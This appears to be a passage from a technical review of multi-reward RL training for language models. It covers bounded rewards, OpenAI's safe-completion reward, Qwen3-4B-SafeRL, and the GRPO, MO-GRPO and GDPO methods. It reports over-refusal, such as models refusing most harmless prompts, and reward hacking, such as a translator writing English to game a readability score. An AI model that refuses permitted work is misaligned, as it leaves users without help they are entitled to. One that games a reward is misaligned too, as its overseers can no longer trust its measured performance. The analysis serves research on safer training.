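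Other settings gave very different results. With m = 1, the model won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons, because it gave evasive answers. This is surprising, since a smaller penalty for harm should make a model less evasive.

Results in the appendix cast further doubt on the main finding. In one run, the settings amounted to adding 3 to every helpfulness score, which leaves the best policy unchanged. This run also won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Adding 5 instead gave 47% on harmlessness and 57% on helpfulness. These differences must come from the training process, either from chance or from the time the algorithm needs to adjust to the offset. Similar variation could explain the transformed version's entire gain.

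### Bounding a reward on both sides

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use σ(r − r_ref), which lies between 0 and 1. Here r_ref is the score of a response from the starting model, so the reward is the estimated probability that a judge prefers the new response to that one.

They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO on a general preference dataset. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of everyday instructions, after adjusting for length. A score of 50% means no improvement.

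| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid, σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, with the 85th percentile as reference | 47.6% |
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardized by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped at one standard deviation from the running mean | 0% |

Standardization did not prevent the collapse, although it keeps the spread of the scores constant. Clipping failed too, probably because its limits move with the running mean, so the upper limit rises with the scores.

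These results come from the end of training runs with a weak KL penalty. In other runs that used the raw score, Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 or capping the reward also reduced the damage. They acknowledge that the sigmoid barely improves the best model found during a run. It mainly keeps performance high for longer, which makes it easier to decide when to stop training.

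The benefit also depends on the algorithm and model. Large raw rewards make it hard for PPO's second network to predict the expected score, a problem GRPO avoids because it doesn't use such a network. With GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on another dataset fell from 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, raw scores did slightly better than the sigmoid, at 84% compared with 81%.

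None of these runs included a separate safety reward, for which a lower bound could cause problems. If a safety score falls from 3 points below the reference to 6 below, the log-sigmoid reward drops by 2.95, but the sigmoid reward drops by less than 0.05. A policy trained with the plain sigmoid would therefore have almost no incentive to choose a bad answer over a catastrophic one.

### The safe-completion reward

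OpenAI combined two bounded scores when it trained GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that this approach was fragile. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic mixture when the question sounded like an engineering problem, but refused a slightly reworded request for the same information.

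The new method judges the response instead of the user's intent. One reward model scores safety, s, and another scores helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h · s.

A response that fully complies with the safety policy gets s = 1, a severe or clear violation gets s = 0, and minor or borderline violations get values in between. A response can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. The invented scores below are for a *dual-use* question, one with both legitimate and harmful uses.

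| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Partial answer without those details | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The partial answer earns the most reward. If the safety policy also ruled out general information, the partial answer's safety score would fall and the refusal with alternatives would earn the most. For a harmless question, the full answer would have s = 1 and earn the maximum reward of 1.

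The reward was only one part of the change. Before reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of direct answers, partial answers within the safety policy, and refusals that point to alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior. The old policy required the model to refuse anything close to a request for instructions, whereas the test under the new one is whether a response would make wrongdoing materially easier.

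### Comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether they used the old refusal method or safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, though those models differ in many ways besides safety training. A language model graded four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

In the controlled pair, safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left overall safety on benign and malicious prompts about the same. Safety fell slightly for malicious requests about illicit behavior. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a 1-to-4 scale. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

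People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior.

| | Refusal training (controlled) | Safe completions (controlled) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, the share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was 33% lower with safe completions. The share was 50% lower for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3.

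The remaining errors were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The controlled pair showed a similar shift. This fits the design of the reward, which is higher for a minor violation than for a severe one, whereas a reward based only on whether the model correctly complied or refused would treat both the same.

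The controlled comparison is good evidence for the method as a whole, and the human ratings matter because the reviewers didn't use OpenAI's own definition of safety. But the comparison doesn't show how much multiplying the two scores contributed, because the fine-tuning examples and reward changed together. Isolating that effect would require a third model trained on the sum of the scores. Part of the helpfulness gain on malicious prompts follows from the grading scale, which gives bare refusals the lowest score and refusals with alternatives a higher one.

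### Scale and offset in a product

A shorter account, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, presents the method as the next step after rule-based rewards, which needed weights fitted to the scale of an existing reward model. When the reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, a weight on either score can't change the balance between them. Doubling every safety score doubles every reward, which leaves the ranking the same and has the same effect as halving β. To give safety more importance, a developer would have to change the formula itself, for example to h · s².

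A gain in safety raises the reward more when the response is more helpful. Raising s by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward of a fully helpful answer but only 0.01 to that of the bare refusal in the example. If the helpfulness model scored bare refusals at zero, they would receive no more reward than dangerous answers. Giving credit for indirect help also supports safety, because it lets the policy decline and still receive a high reward.

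Multiplying h by s can also favor a moderately unsafe answer over a bare refusal. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.3 earns 0.27, while a bare refusal earns 0.10. Safety then depends on the policy finding a better alternative, such as the refusal that earns 0.50.

Adding a constant to one score does change the ranking. Suppose the safety model compresses its scores into the range from 0.2 to 1. The dangerous full answer in the table then earns 0.20 instead of zero, twice as much as the bare refusal. If these were the only two responses and were equally likely before training, the best policy with β = 0.1 would give the dangerous answer 73% of the time instead of 27%. Compressing the helpfulness scores the same way would favor refusals, raising the reward for the bare refusal from 0.10 to 0.28.

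The balance between safety and helpfulness therefore depends on how the two reward models distribute their scores. Yuan and colleagues define the ends of the safety scale but describe the middle only as borderline, low-severity violations. If the safety model were replaced with one that ranks responses identically but rarely gives scores near zero, the reward would deter unsafe responses less, even with the same formula.

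Zhang and colleagues treat the offset as a deliberate setting. A plain product gives every severely harmful response a zero, but they want a detailed harmful answer to rank below a vague one. They therefore shift the safety factor below zero for harmful responses, so that extra helpfulness lowers the product. When they trained a model directly on pairs of responses, this shift slightly raised the share of harmless responses, from 92.9% to 95.2%, without making the model less helpful (its AlpacaEval score rose from 12.8 to 13.3).

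A higher product doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) also multiplies safety by helpfulness, and it compares two training algorithms. In its language-learning test, switching from one algorithm to the other raised the average product from 3.65 to 3.88. Helpfulness rose from 3.99 to 4.71, but safety fell from 0.99 to 0.83. Across the study, gains in the product often came from greater helpfulness, with safety about the same or slightly lower.

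*SafeSearch* (2025), which trains models to search the web, prevents this exchange within a single answer. On safety-related prompts, every unsafe final answer gets the same negative score, and only safe answers earn credit for helpfulness. The developer then has to choose where to draw the line between safe and unsafe, and an answer near that line can lose all its credit because of a small grading error.

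## Qwen3-4B-SafeRL: refusals when only safety is rewarded

A developer can also leave helpfulness out of the reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a small language model trained on a safety score alone. The model became almost perfectly safe and refused nearly every request in the safety test. The team then trained another version on a reward that also counted helpfulness and penalized refusals, and released it for download as Qwen3-4B-SafeRL.

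### The two rewards

Both rewards rely on Qwen3Guard, a classifier that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe and also detects refusals. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first ("thinking" mode). The guard-only reward is

r = 1 if the reasoning and the final answer are both safe; otherwise r = 0.

Controversial text counts as not safe. The hybrid reward adds W, a helpfulness score from a reward model called WorldPM:

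- r = min(−10, W) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- r = min(−5, W) if the answer is a refusal
- r = W otherwise

If W never falls below −5, every refusal scores −5 and every unsafe response scores −10, however well written. These caps are in WorldPM's units, so their effect depends on its scale and offset. If a helpfulness model gave typical responses a score of −12, neither cap would change those scores, and the reward would not depend on safety.

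All training prompts were harmful. The team took them from WildJailbreak, a public collection of plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, and had Qwen3-4B write eight responses to each. It dropped prompts where all eight were safe or all eight unsafe, since the guard-only reward would not distinguish among their responses. This left 13,700 samples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode. The team trained the model with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that also standardizes rewards within each group of responses.

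Because every training prompt was harmful, the hybrid reward penalized refusals even where a refusal would be appropriate. To score well, the policy had to give a safe reply that Qwen3Guard did not classify as a refusal, such as general information or a harmless alternative.

### Safety and refusals after training

The test set had 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, also from WildJailbreak. The team used WildGuard and the much larger language model Qwen3-235B as judges, to avoid grading the policy with the classifier used to train it. They also used WildGuard to count refusals.

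| Mode | Reward | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | Before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Non-thinking | Guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Non-thinking | Hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |
| Thinking | Before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% |
| Thinking | Guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| Thinking | Hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% |

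Refusing harmful prompts is reasonable, but the guard-only model must also have refused many harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, then even if the model refused every harmful prompt, it also refused at least 64% of the harmless ones in non-thinking mode and about half in thinking mode. If the rate covers only the harmless prompts, the model refused nearly all of them.

The hybrid reward reduced refusals below their original level, but the measured loss of safety depends on the judge. In non-thinking mode, WildGuard rated 1.9% of the hybrid model's responses unsafe, while Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe. The judges agree about the guard-only model because refusals are easy to classify. They differ on substantive replies to harmful requests, where *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* also found poor agreement between automatic judges.

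The team also plotted safety and refusal rates during training and concluded that the hybrid reward made the model steadily safer without increasing refusals. Qwen3Guard measured both rates, so the curves mainly show how well each policy learned to satisfy its own reward. The final results from the other judges are better evidence.

General abilities changed much less than refusals. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to difficult everyday requests. The other tests cover competition mathematics (AIME25), programming (LiveCodeBench) and advanced science (GPQA).

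| Mode | Reward | Arena-Hard | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | Before training | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Non-thinking | Guard-only | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Non-thinking | Hybrid | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking | Before training | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Thinking | Guard-only | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Thinking | Hybrid | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

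A model that refuses over 95% of requests in a safety test can score almost normally on standard benchmarks, because few of their questions sound dangerous. The hybrid model improved on Arena-Hard, as expected, since its reward includes a general helpfulness score. Its largest loss was 4.7 points on GPQA in thinking mode, which weakens the team's conclusion that the model kept its general capability.

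### Why refusing is the cheapest way to a high score

The guard-only reward gives refusals and safe, useful answers the same score of 1, so in theory the policy should keep them in their original proportions. Suppose the starting model responds to a harmful prompt with a harmful answer 40% of the time, a careful answer 50% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time. If the guard accepts all refusals and 80% of the careful answers, acceptable careful answers are four times as common as refusals. The best policy under a weak KL penalty would keep that ratio and drop almost everything else.

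Training follows a different path because the policy can't initially distinguish careful answers that will pass from those that won't. The average reward starts at 0.5. Refusals score 1.0 and careful answers score 0.8, so both become more common. Once the harmful answers are gone, the average rises above 0.8, so training makes careful answers less common too.

The policy could avoid this by learning to write careful answers that always pass, but what makes an answer acceptable varies by prompt, while the same stock refusal works for every prompt. Reinforcing the refusal on one prompt also makes it more likely on others.

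The measured rates support this explanation. Before training, WildGuard judged 35.3% of the non-thinking responses unsafe and 12.9% to be refusals. If both rates cover the same prompts, replacing every unsafe response with a refusal would have raised the refusal rate to 48%. With Qwen3-235B as the judge of safety, the figure would have been 65%. The actual rate after training was 96.6%, so training must also have replaced many answers that were already safe.

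Group standardization shows why the hybrid reward can reverse this drift. The table gives the advantage of a refusal in three invented groups of eight responses, assuming that every safe answer has a WorldPM score of 1.

| Responses in the group | Advantage of a refusal, guard-only | Advantage of a refusal, hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 7 unsafe answers, 1 refusal | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| 3 unsafe answers, 2 refusals, 3 safe answers | +0.77 | −0.08 |
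| 4 refusals, 4 safe answers | 0 | −1.00 |

Both rewards favor refusals over unsafe answers. As safe answers appear, the hybrid reward begins to discourage refusals. The guard-only reward gives no signal once all eight responses are safe, so it does not correct a policy that has drifted into refusing.

The hybrid reward added both a helpfulness score from WorldPM and a penalty for refusals. A run without the penalty would show whether the helpfulness score alone is enough to limit refusals. The penalty also relies on Qwen3Guard to detect refusals, and on the WildGuardTest benchmark about 17% of the responses it flagged as refusals were not refusals. In training, such errors would penalize cautious but useful answers.

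### Helpfulness with an effective weight of zero

The guard-only reward gives helpfulness an effective weight of zero. A developer who sums a safety reward and a helpfulness reward gets close to this if the safety weight is very large or if the helpfulness model's scores barely differ between responses.

Helpfulness still changes when its effective weight is zero. When safety is the whole reward, the advantage correlates with helpfulness exactly as much as safety does. That correlation is usually negative on harmful prompts, where detailed answers tend to be dangerous and refusals are safe but unhelpful. Training then lowers helpfulness, and the effect can spread to prompts where the two goals don't conflict.

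Anthropic had a milder form of the problem in an early chat model, even though the model was also rewarded for helpfulness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that many early policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The model that Wang and colleagues later trained on raw harmlessness scores had a similar habit.

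Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. During training, the policy's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range in the human comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the usual range. They argued that replying "I can't answer that" is probably enough to get a very good harmlessness score. To use this reply, a model only has to recognize harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful.

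Anthropic's data collection method made the problem worse. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then chose the *more harmful* of two responses. The data therefore showed what to avoid but gave little guidance on how to reply well to a harmful request, such as by explaining the danger or trying to change the user's mind. The reward model did not learn to score anything much higher than a refusal because it had no better examples to learn from.

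Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. This is consistent with the team's diagnosis, but Bai and colleagues describe an early stage of their project and don't report a controlled comparison of different shares. They planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response. In early trials, some workers had found it confusing to try to provoke harmful responses while also choosing the less harmful one.

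### Stacked penalties

Several small penalties can together outweigh a positive reward. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model to write social media posts about news articles. The model earned rewards, typically between 0.1 and 0.8, for resembling posts that had done well on the social network Bluesky, and received penalties for faults such as copying the prompt, repeating itself or writing nearly identical posts. They report that these penalties could add up to −0.85 and that the model reverted to repeating familiar text, including its own instructions.

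This is plausible because an original post with a reward of 0.4 and the full penalty scores −0.45, while a copied text with no reward and only the largest copying penalty scores −0.3. Copying therefore scores higher, even though the designers explicitly penalized it. For a similar reason, a model can end up abstaining from factual questions when the penalty for wrong answers is too large.

The report is weak evidence. It comes from two independent authors working with a very small model, and it contains no controlled comparison of penalty sizes. They also rewrote the model's instructions because the model was copying from them, so the smaller penalties may not explain all of the improvement. They left a full evaluation to future work.

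The figures are also inconsistent. Krishnan and Evans give −0.85 as the total penalty that caused the collapse, but later as the total after they had cut the penalties from −2.8. They recommend keeping the maximum penalty below half the typical positive reward, and −0.85 breaks that rule for every reward in their stated range. The project also didn't involve safety refusals. It illustrates how penalties can add up, but not how large a safety penalty can safely be.

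### Reward models that prefer refusals

Over-refusal can also occur when helpfulness has plenty of weight, if the reward model ranks refusals above good answers. Tanwar and Atanasova tested their small reward models on prompts with a known better response. The table shows how often each kind of model gave that response the higher score on XSTest and on part of RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark.

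| Training data of the reward model | XSTest, should answer | XSTest, should refuse | RM-Bench, should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 5.8% | 98.7% | 11.6% |
| Helpfulness only | 91.4% | 11.5% | 91.7% |
| Both | 63.9% | 86.1% | 57.8% |

The harmlessness-only model scored the wrong response higher on about 94% of the XSTest prompts that should be answered. Adding helpfulness data reduced this to 36%, which still strongly encourages needless refusals. Rescaling such a model's scores doesn't help, because their order stays the same. A separate helpfulness reward with enough weight could outweigh them, but it would also do so on harmful prompts.

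The bias was hard to separate from the model's useful knowledge. When Tanwar and Atanasova switched off the 10% of neurons most active on harmlessness data, the harmlessness-only model's accuracy rose by 27 points on prompts it should answer but fell by almost the same amount on prompts it should refuse.

These reward models were trained on data that Bai and colleagues collected, so they may have inherited its lack of good replies to harmful requests. They were also small, and Tanwar and Atanasova didn't train any policies with them. But the OpenAI reward model that Mu and colleagues had to repair had a similar bias, and the policy trained on it did refuse safe requests.

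### Too few harmless prompts

The Qwen3-4B-SafeRL experiment changed the reward but kept the prompts the same. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They used their method, TARS, to train a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason about safety before answering. An automatic moderation service gave each response harm scores between 0 and 1. The safety reward was 1 if the highest harm score was below 0.1, and 1 minus that score otherwise.

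Trained on only harmful prompts with this reward, the model quickly reached the maximum score, gave much shorter responses, and refused even harmless prompts. This reproduces the guard-only collapse with a different model, classifier and training algorithm, so a peculiarity of Qwen3Guard is unlikely to have caused the collapse.

Kim and colleagues then tried two remedies. One replaced the safety score on harmful prompts with the score from a general reward model that also reflects helpfulness. The other kept the safety score for harmful prompts but mixed in harmless prompts, which used the general reward model's score. Both produced similar trade-offs between safety and refusals, though mixing prompts gave a wider range of them.

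When training mixes harmful and harmless prompts, helpfulness still has an effective weight of zero on the harmful ones, as it did on the tagged prompts in Llama 2-Chat. But a policy that gives the same stock refusal to every prompt loses reward on the harmless ones, which counteracts the refusals. Developers therefore can't judge the balance between safety and helpfulness from the rewards on only one kind of prompt.

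The team trained models on sets of 2,000 prompts, varying the harmful share from 10% to 90%. A larger harmful share made the model safer but also increased refusals and shortened its reasoning. The ratio of prompts had a similar effect in OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards. Adding OR-Bench prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless, reduced refusals on XSTest without making the model less safe. These prompts resemble those in XSTest, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds of requests.

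In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) still mix in harmless prompts to keep the model from collapsing into refusals. They find that training models to reason about safety only partly reduces over-refusal, and that TARS leads to more refusals of harmless requests than their newer method.

Supervised fine-tuning can cause needless refusals even without any reward. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports the effects of training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on toxic prompts paired with refusals. The models resisted more than 90% of attacks, but their rejection rates on prompts that only seemed toxic rose above 20%. The paper's explanation is that when a model represents a harmless prompt much like a toxic one, learning to refuse the toxic prompt also makes it more likely to refuse the harmless one. A policy can therefore already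 tend to over-refuse before reinforcement learning applies any reward weights.

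## Normalizing the sum or each reward: GRPO, MO-GRPO and GDPO

When training uses several rewards, the balance between them also depends on when the algorithm standardizes the scores. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, and developers usually add up each response's rewards before standardizing the totals. Two newer methods, MO-GRPO and GDPO, standardize each reward separately before adding them. This makes the balance independent of each reward model's scale, but it discards information about how far apart the scores were.

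### Standardizing the total

GRPO standardizes R, the weighted sum of a response's rewards, within each group of G responses to a prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group's advantages the same spread but leaves each reward's share of the total unchanged. The reward with the widest spread therefore dominates, as the correlation formula for summed rewards shows.

If all responses satisfy a reward, it cancels out, and the division then enlarges the remaining differences. Kim and Kumar describe an example from safety training. On harmful prompts, they added a reward for safe final answers to a competing reward based on the harmfulness of the preceding reasoning. The answer reward saturated early, and the reasoning reward then dominated. This made the reasoning on harmless prompts more harmful too, which reduced helpfulness and worsened over-refusal.

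A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the advantage is R minus the group mean. Its designers wanted to correct a bias toward prompts where nearly all responses score the same, such as very easy or very hard questions, because dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the advantages on those prompts. Omitting the division doesn't change the balance between rewards within a group, because GRPO divides every advantage in the group by the same number. Ichihara and colleagues prove that the reward with the widest spread dominates in Dr. GRPO as well. Without the division, the size of the update also depends on the rewards' scale, since doubling every reward doubles every advantage.

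### MO-GRPO

Ichihara and colleagues propose standardizing each reward R_i within the group before adding, so the advantage A is

A = sum over i of (R_i − mean of R_i)/(standard deviation of R_i).

For two rewards with correlation ρ, MO-GRPO's advantage has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with each reward in large groups. In the earlier example of uncorrelated rewards with spreads of 1 and 5, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.98 under GRPO, and both are 0.71 under MO-GRPO. When the rewards had a correlation of −0.5, GRPO's advantage had a correlation of −0.33 with the first reward, while MO-GRPO's has a correlation of 0.50 with both.

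With two equally weighted rewards, this correlation can't be negative, so training no longer pushes against either one. The correlation can still be negative with three rewards. For example, if a safety reward has a correlation of −0.6 with each of two helpfulness rewards, and those two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the advantage has a correlation of −0.13 with the safety reward even after separate standardization.

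Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it leaves MO-GRPO's advantages unchanged. A developer can therefore replace a safety model with one that doubles every score without changing the trade-off. Likewise, a weight λ on the safety score has no effect unless the developer applies it after standardization.

### Noisy rewards and translations that weren't Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of 50 actions, each with a fixed true value. Each of three rewards was this value plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second, so that the two partly conflicted. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the two less noisy rewards. MO-GRPO improved on all three and found a better policy faster.

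This is because the summed reward GRPO used was mostly noise. For a policy that still picks actions at random, the summed reward has a correlation of about 0.30 with an action's true value. Standardizing each reward before summing raises this to 0.91. But the test favors MO-GRPO, because the reward with the widest spread is also the least reliable. If it were the most reliable, standardizing each reward separately would give more influence to the less reliable rewards.

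The researchers then trained three models with about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The two rewards were BLEURT, which estimates accuracy by comparing the translation with a reference, and jReadability, which measures how easy Japanese text is to read. With GRPO, the Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one case it paraphrased the English source in English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The MO-GRPO model's Japanese translation scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

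The last column below shows how often GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in training, preferred the trained model's translations to the starting model's.

| Model | Method | Readability | Accuracy | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | Before training | 0.70 | 0.66 | – |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.86 | 0.62 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | Dr. GRPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 68.4% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.76 | 0.69 | 76.8% |
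| Qwen | Before training | 0.66 | 0.67 | – |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.74 | 0.65 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | Dr. GRPO | 0.66 | 0.67 | 69.6% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | Before training | 0.67 | 0.65 | – |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.90 | 0.60 | 35.6% |
| Llama | Dr. GRPO | 0.77 | 0.63 | 42.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.66 | 68.8% |

GRPO improved readability but reduced accuracy in all three models, while MO-GRPO did not reduce accuracy in any of them. With Qwen, MO-GRPO hardly changed either score, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time. The judge's preference must reflect something that neither reward measures.

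Translation into Chinese gave a similar result. The Llama model wrote something other than Chinese in 14.7% of cases before training, 68.7% after GRPO, 70.7% after Dr. GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. When the researchers added a large penalty for text that wasn'tChinese, the rate fell to 1.2% for both GRPO and Dr. GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO. With the penalty, the judge preferred GRPO's translations to the starting model's 71.5% of the time and preferred MO-GRPO's 74.0% of the time. Most of MO-GRPO's advantage had come from avoiding a loophole in the readability reward, which developers could also close with a penalty.

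In another run, Ichihara and colleagues also prevented the collapse without standardizing within each group. They measured each reward's mean and standard deviation on older translation data and used these fixed values throughout training. The results were only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's, but the right values differed between kinds of text, which made learning unstable.

MO-GRPO can stall when rewards conflict strongly, because √((1 + ρ)/2) approaches zero as ρ approaches −1. Ichihara and colleagues trained a Qwen model with two rewards, one from a general reward model that favors long answers and one for staying near a reference length. GRPO raised the reward model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. They consider this the right outcome when both goals matter equally, but warn that equal weights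 can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style.

### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) proposes the same separate standardization to solve a different problem. GRPO can give the same advantages to groups with quite different rewards. In the simplest case, there are two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. The table shows the advantage of the response with the higher total, and the other response gets the negative of that number.

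| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

When one of two responses in a group satisfies neither reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it satisfies one reward or both. GDPO adds 0.71 for each reward satisfied, so satisfying both doubles the advantage. Dr. GRPO also separates the two cases, but in larger groups it preserves far fewer distinctions than GDPO.

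GDPO doesn't preserve every difference between reward combinations. Liu and colleagues mention a group in which two responses satisfy only the first reward and a third satisfies only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal, and they state that GDPO does. At equal weights, however, the two standardized rewards are negatives of each other and cancel. Unequal weights or a third reward would prevent this.

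GDPO multiplies each standardized reward by its weight, adds the results, and standardizes these sums again over the whole batch of prompts. The sum of K uncorrelated standardized rewards has a standard deviation of √K, so without this step each additional reward would make the updates larger. Some runs without it failed to converge.

The batch step divides all advantages by the same number, so it doesn't change the balance between rewards. But when one reward saturates, the step enlarges the advantages from the others. If one of two uncorrelated, equally weighted rewards stops varying, the standard deviation of the sums falls from √2 to 1, and the other reward's advantages grow by 41%.

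### Tool calling, mathematics and coding

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the model chose the right tool and arguments, and the other was 1 for the correct output format and 0 otherwise. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. GDPO's advantage was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 and 0.6 percentage points. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its outputs were correctly formatted.

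GDPO's gain may come more from equalizing the two scales than from preserving distinctions, since the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. The mathematics experiment avoids this difference in range because both of its rewards are 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

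| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GRPO and GDPO both shortened the answers but lowered accuracy. GDPO lowered it less, though GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate on easier competitions. The smallest model's GRPO run began to deteriorate after about 400 steps, while its GDPO run kept improving.

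For coding, the team rewarded passing tests and keeping correct programs short. On four benchmarks, GDPO's test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's. When the team added a third reward for programs that run without errors, the two methods had about the same pass rate, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs.

Later comparisons by other teams found smaller differences. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained to write database queries averaged 65.4% accuracy with GRPO and 67.3% with GDPO, but repeated runs varied by more than a point. On instructions with many constraints, GDPO's gains were 0.3 and 0.1 points. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mathematics experiment and found that after 50 steps, GRPO gave slightly more answers that were both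 correct and short enough on all three models. GDPO's advantage in that experiment may therefore appear only in longer runs.

### When one reward is easier than the other

Standardizing each reward separately doesn't guarantee that nominal weights work as intended. Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight for the 7-billion-parameter model. Length weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not consistently upward. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

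The length reward was much easier to satisfy. In runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it came close to its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness dropped. Giving an easy reward a smaller weight may make the policy learn to satisfy it more slowly without changing the final policy.

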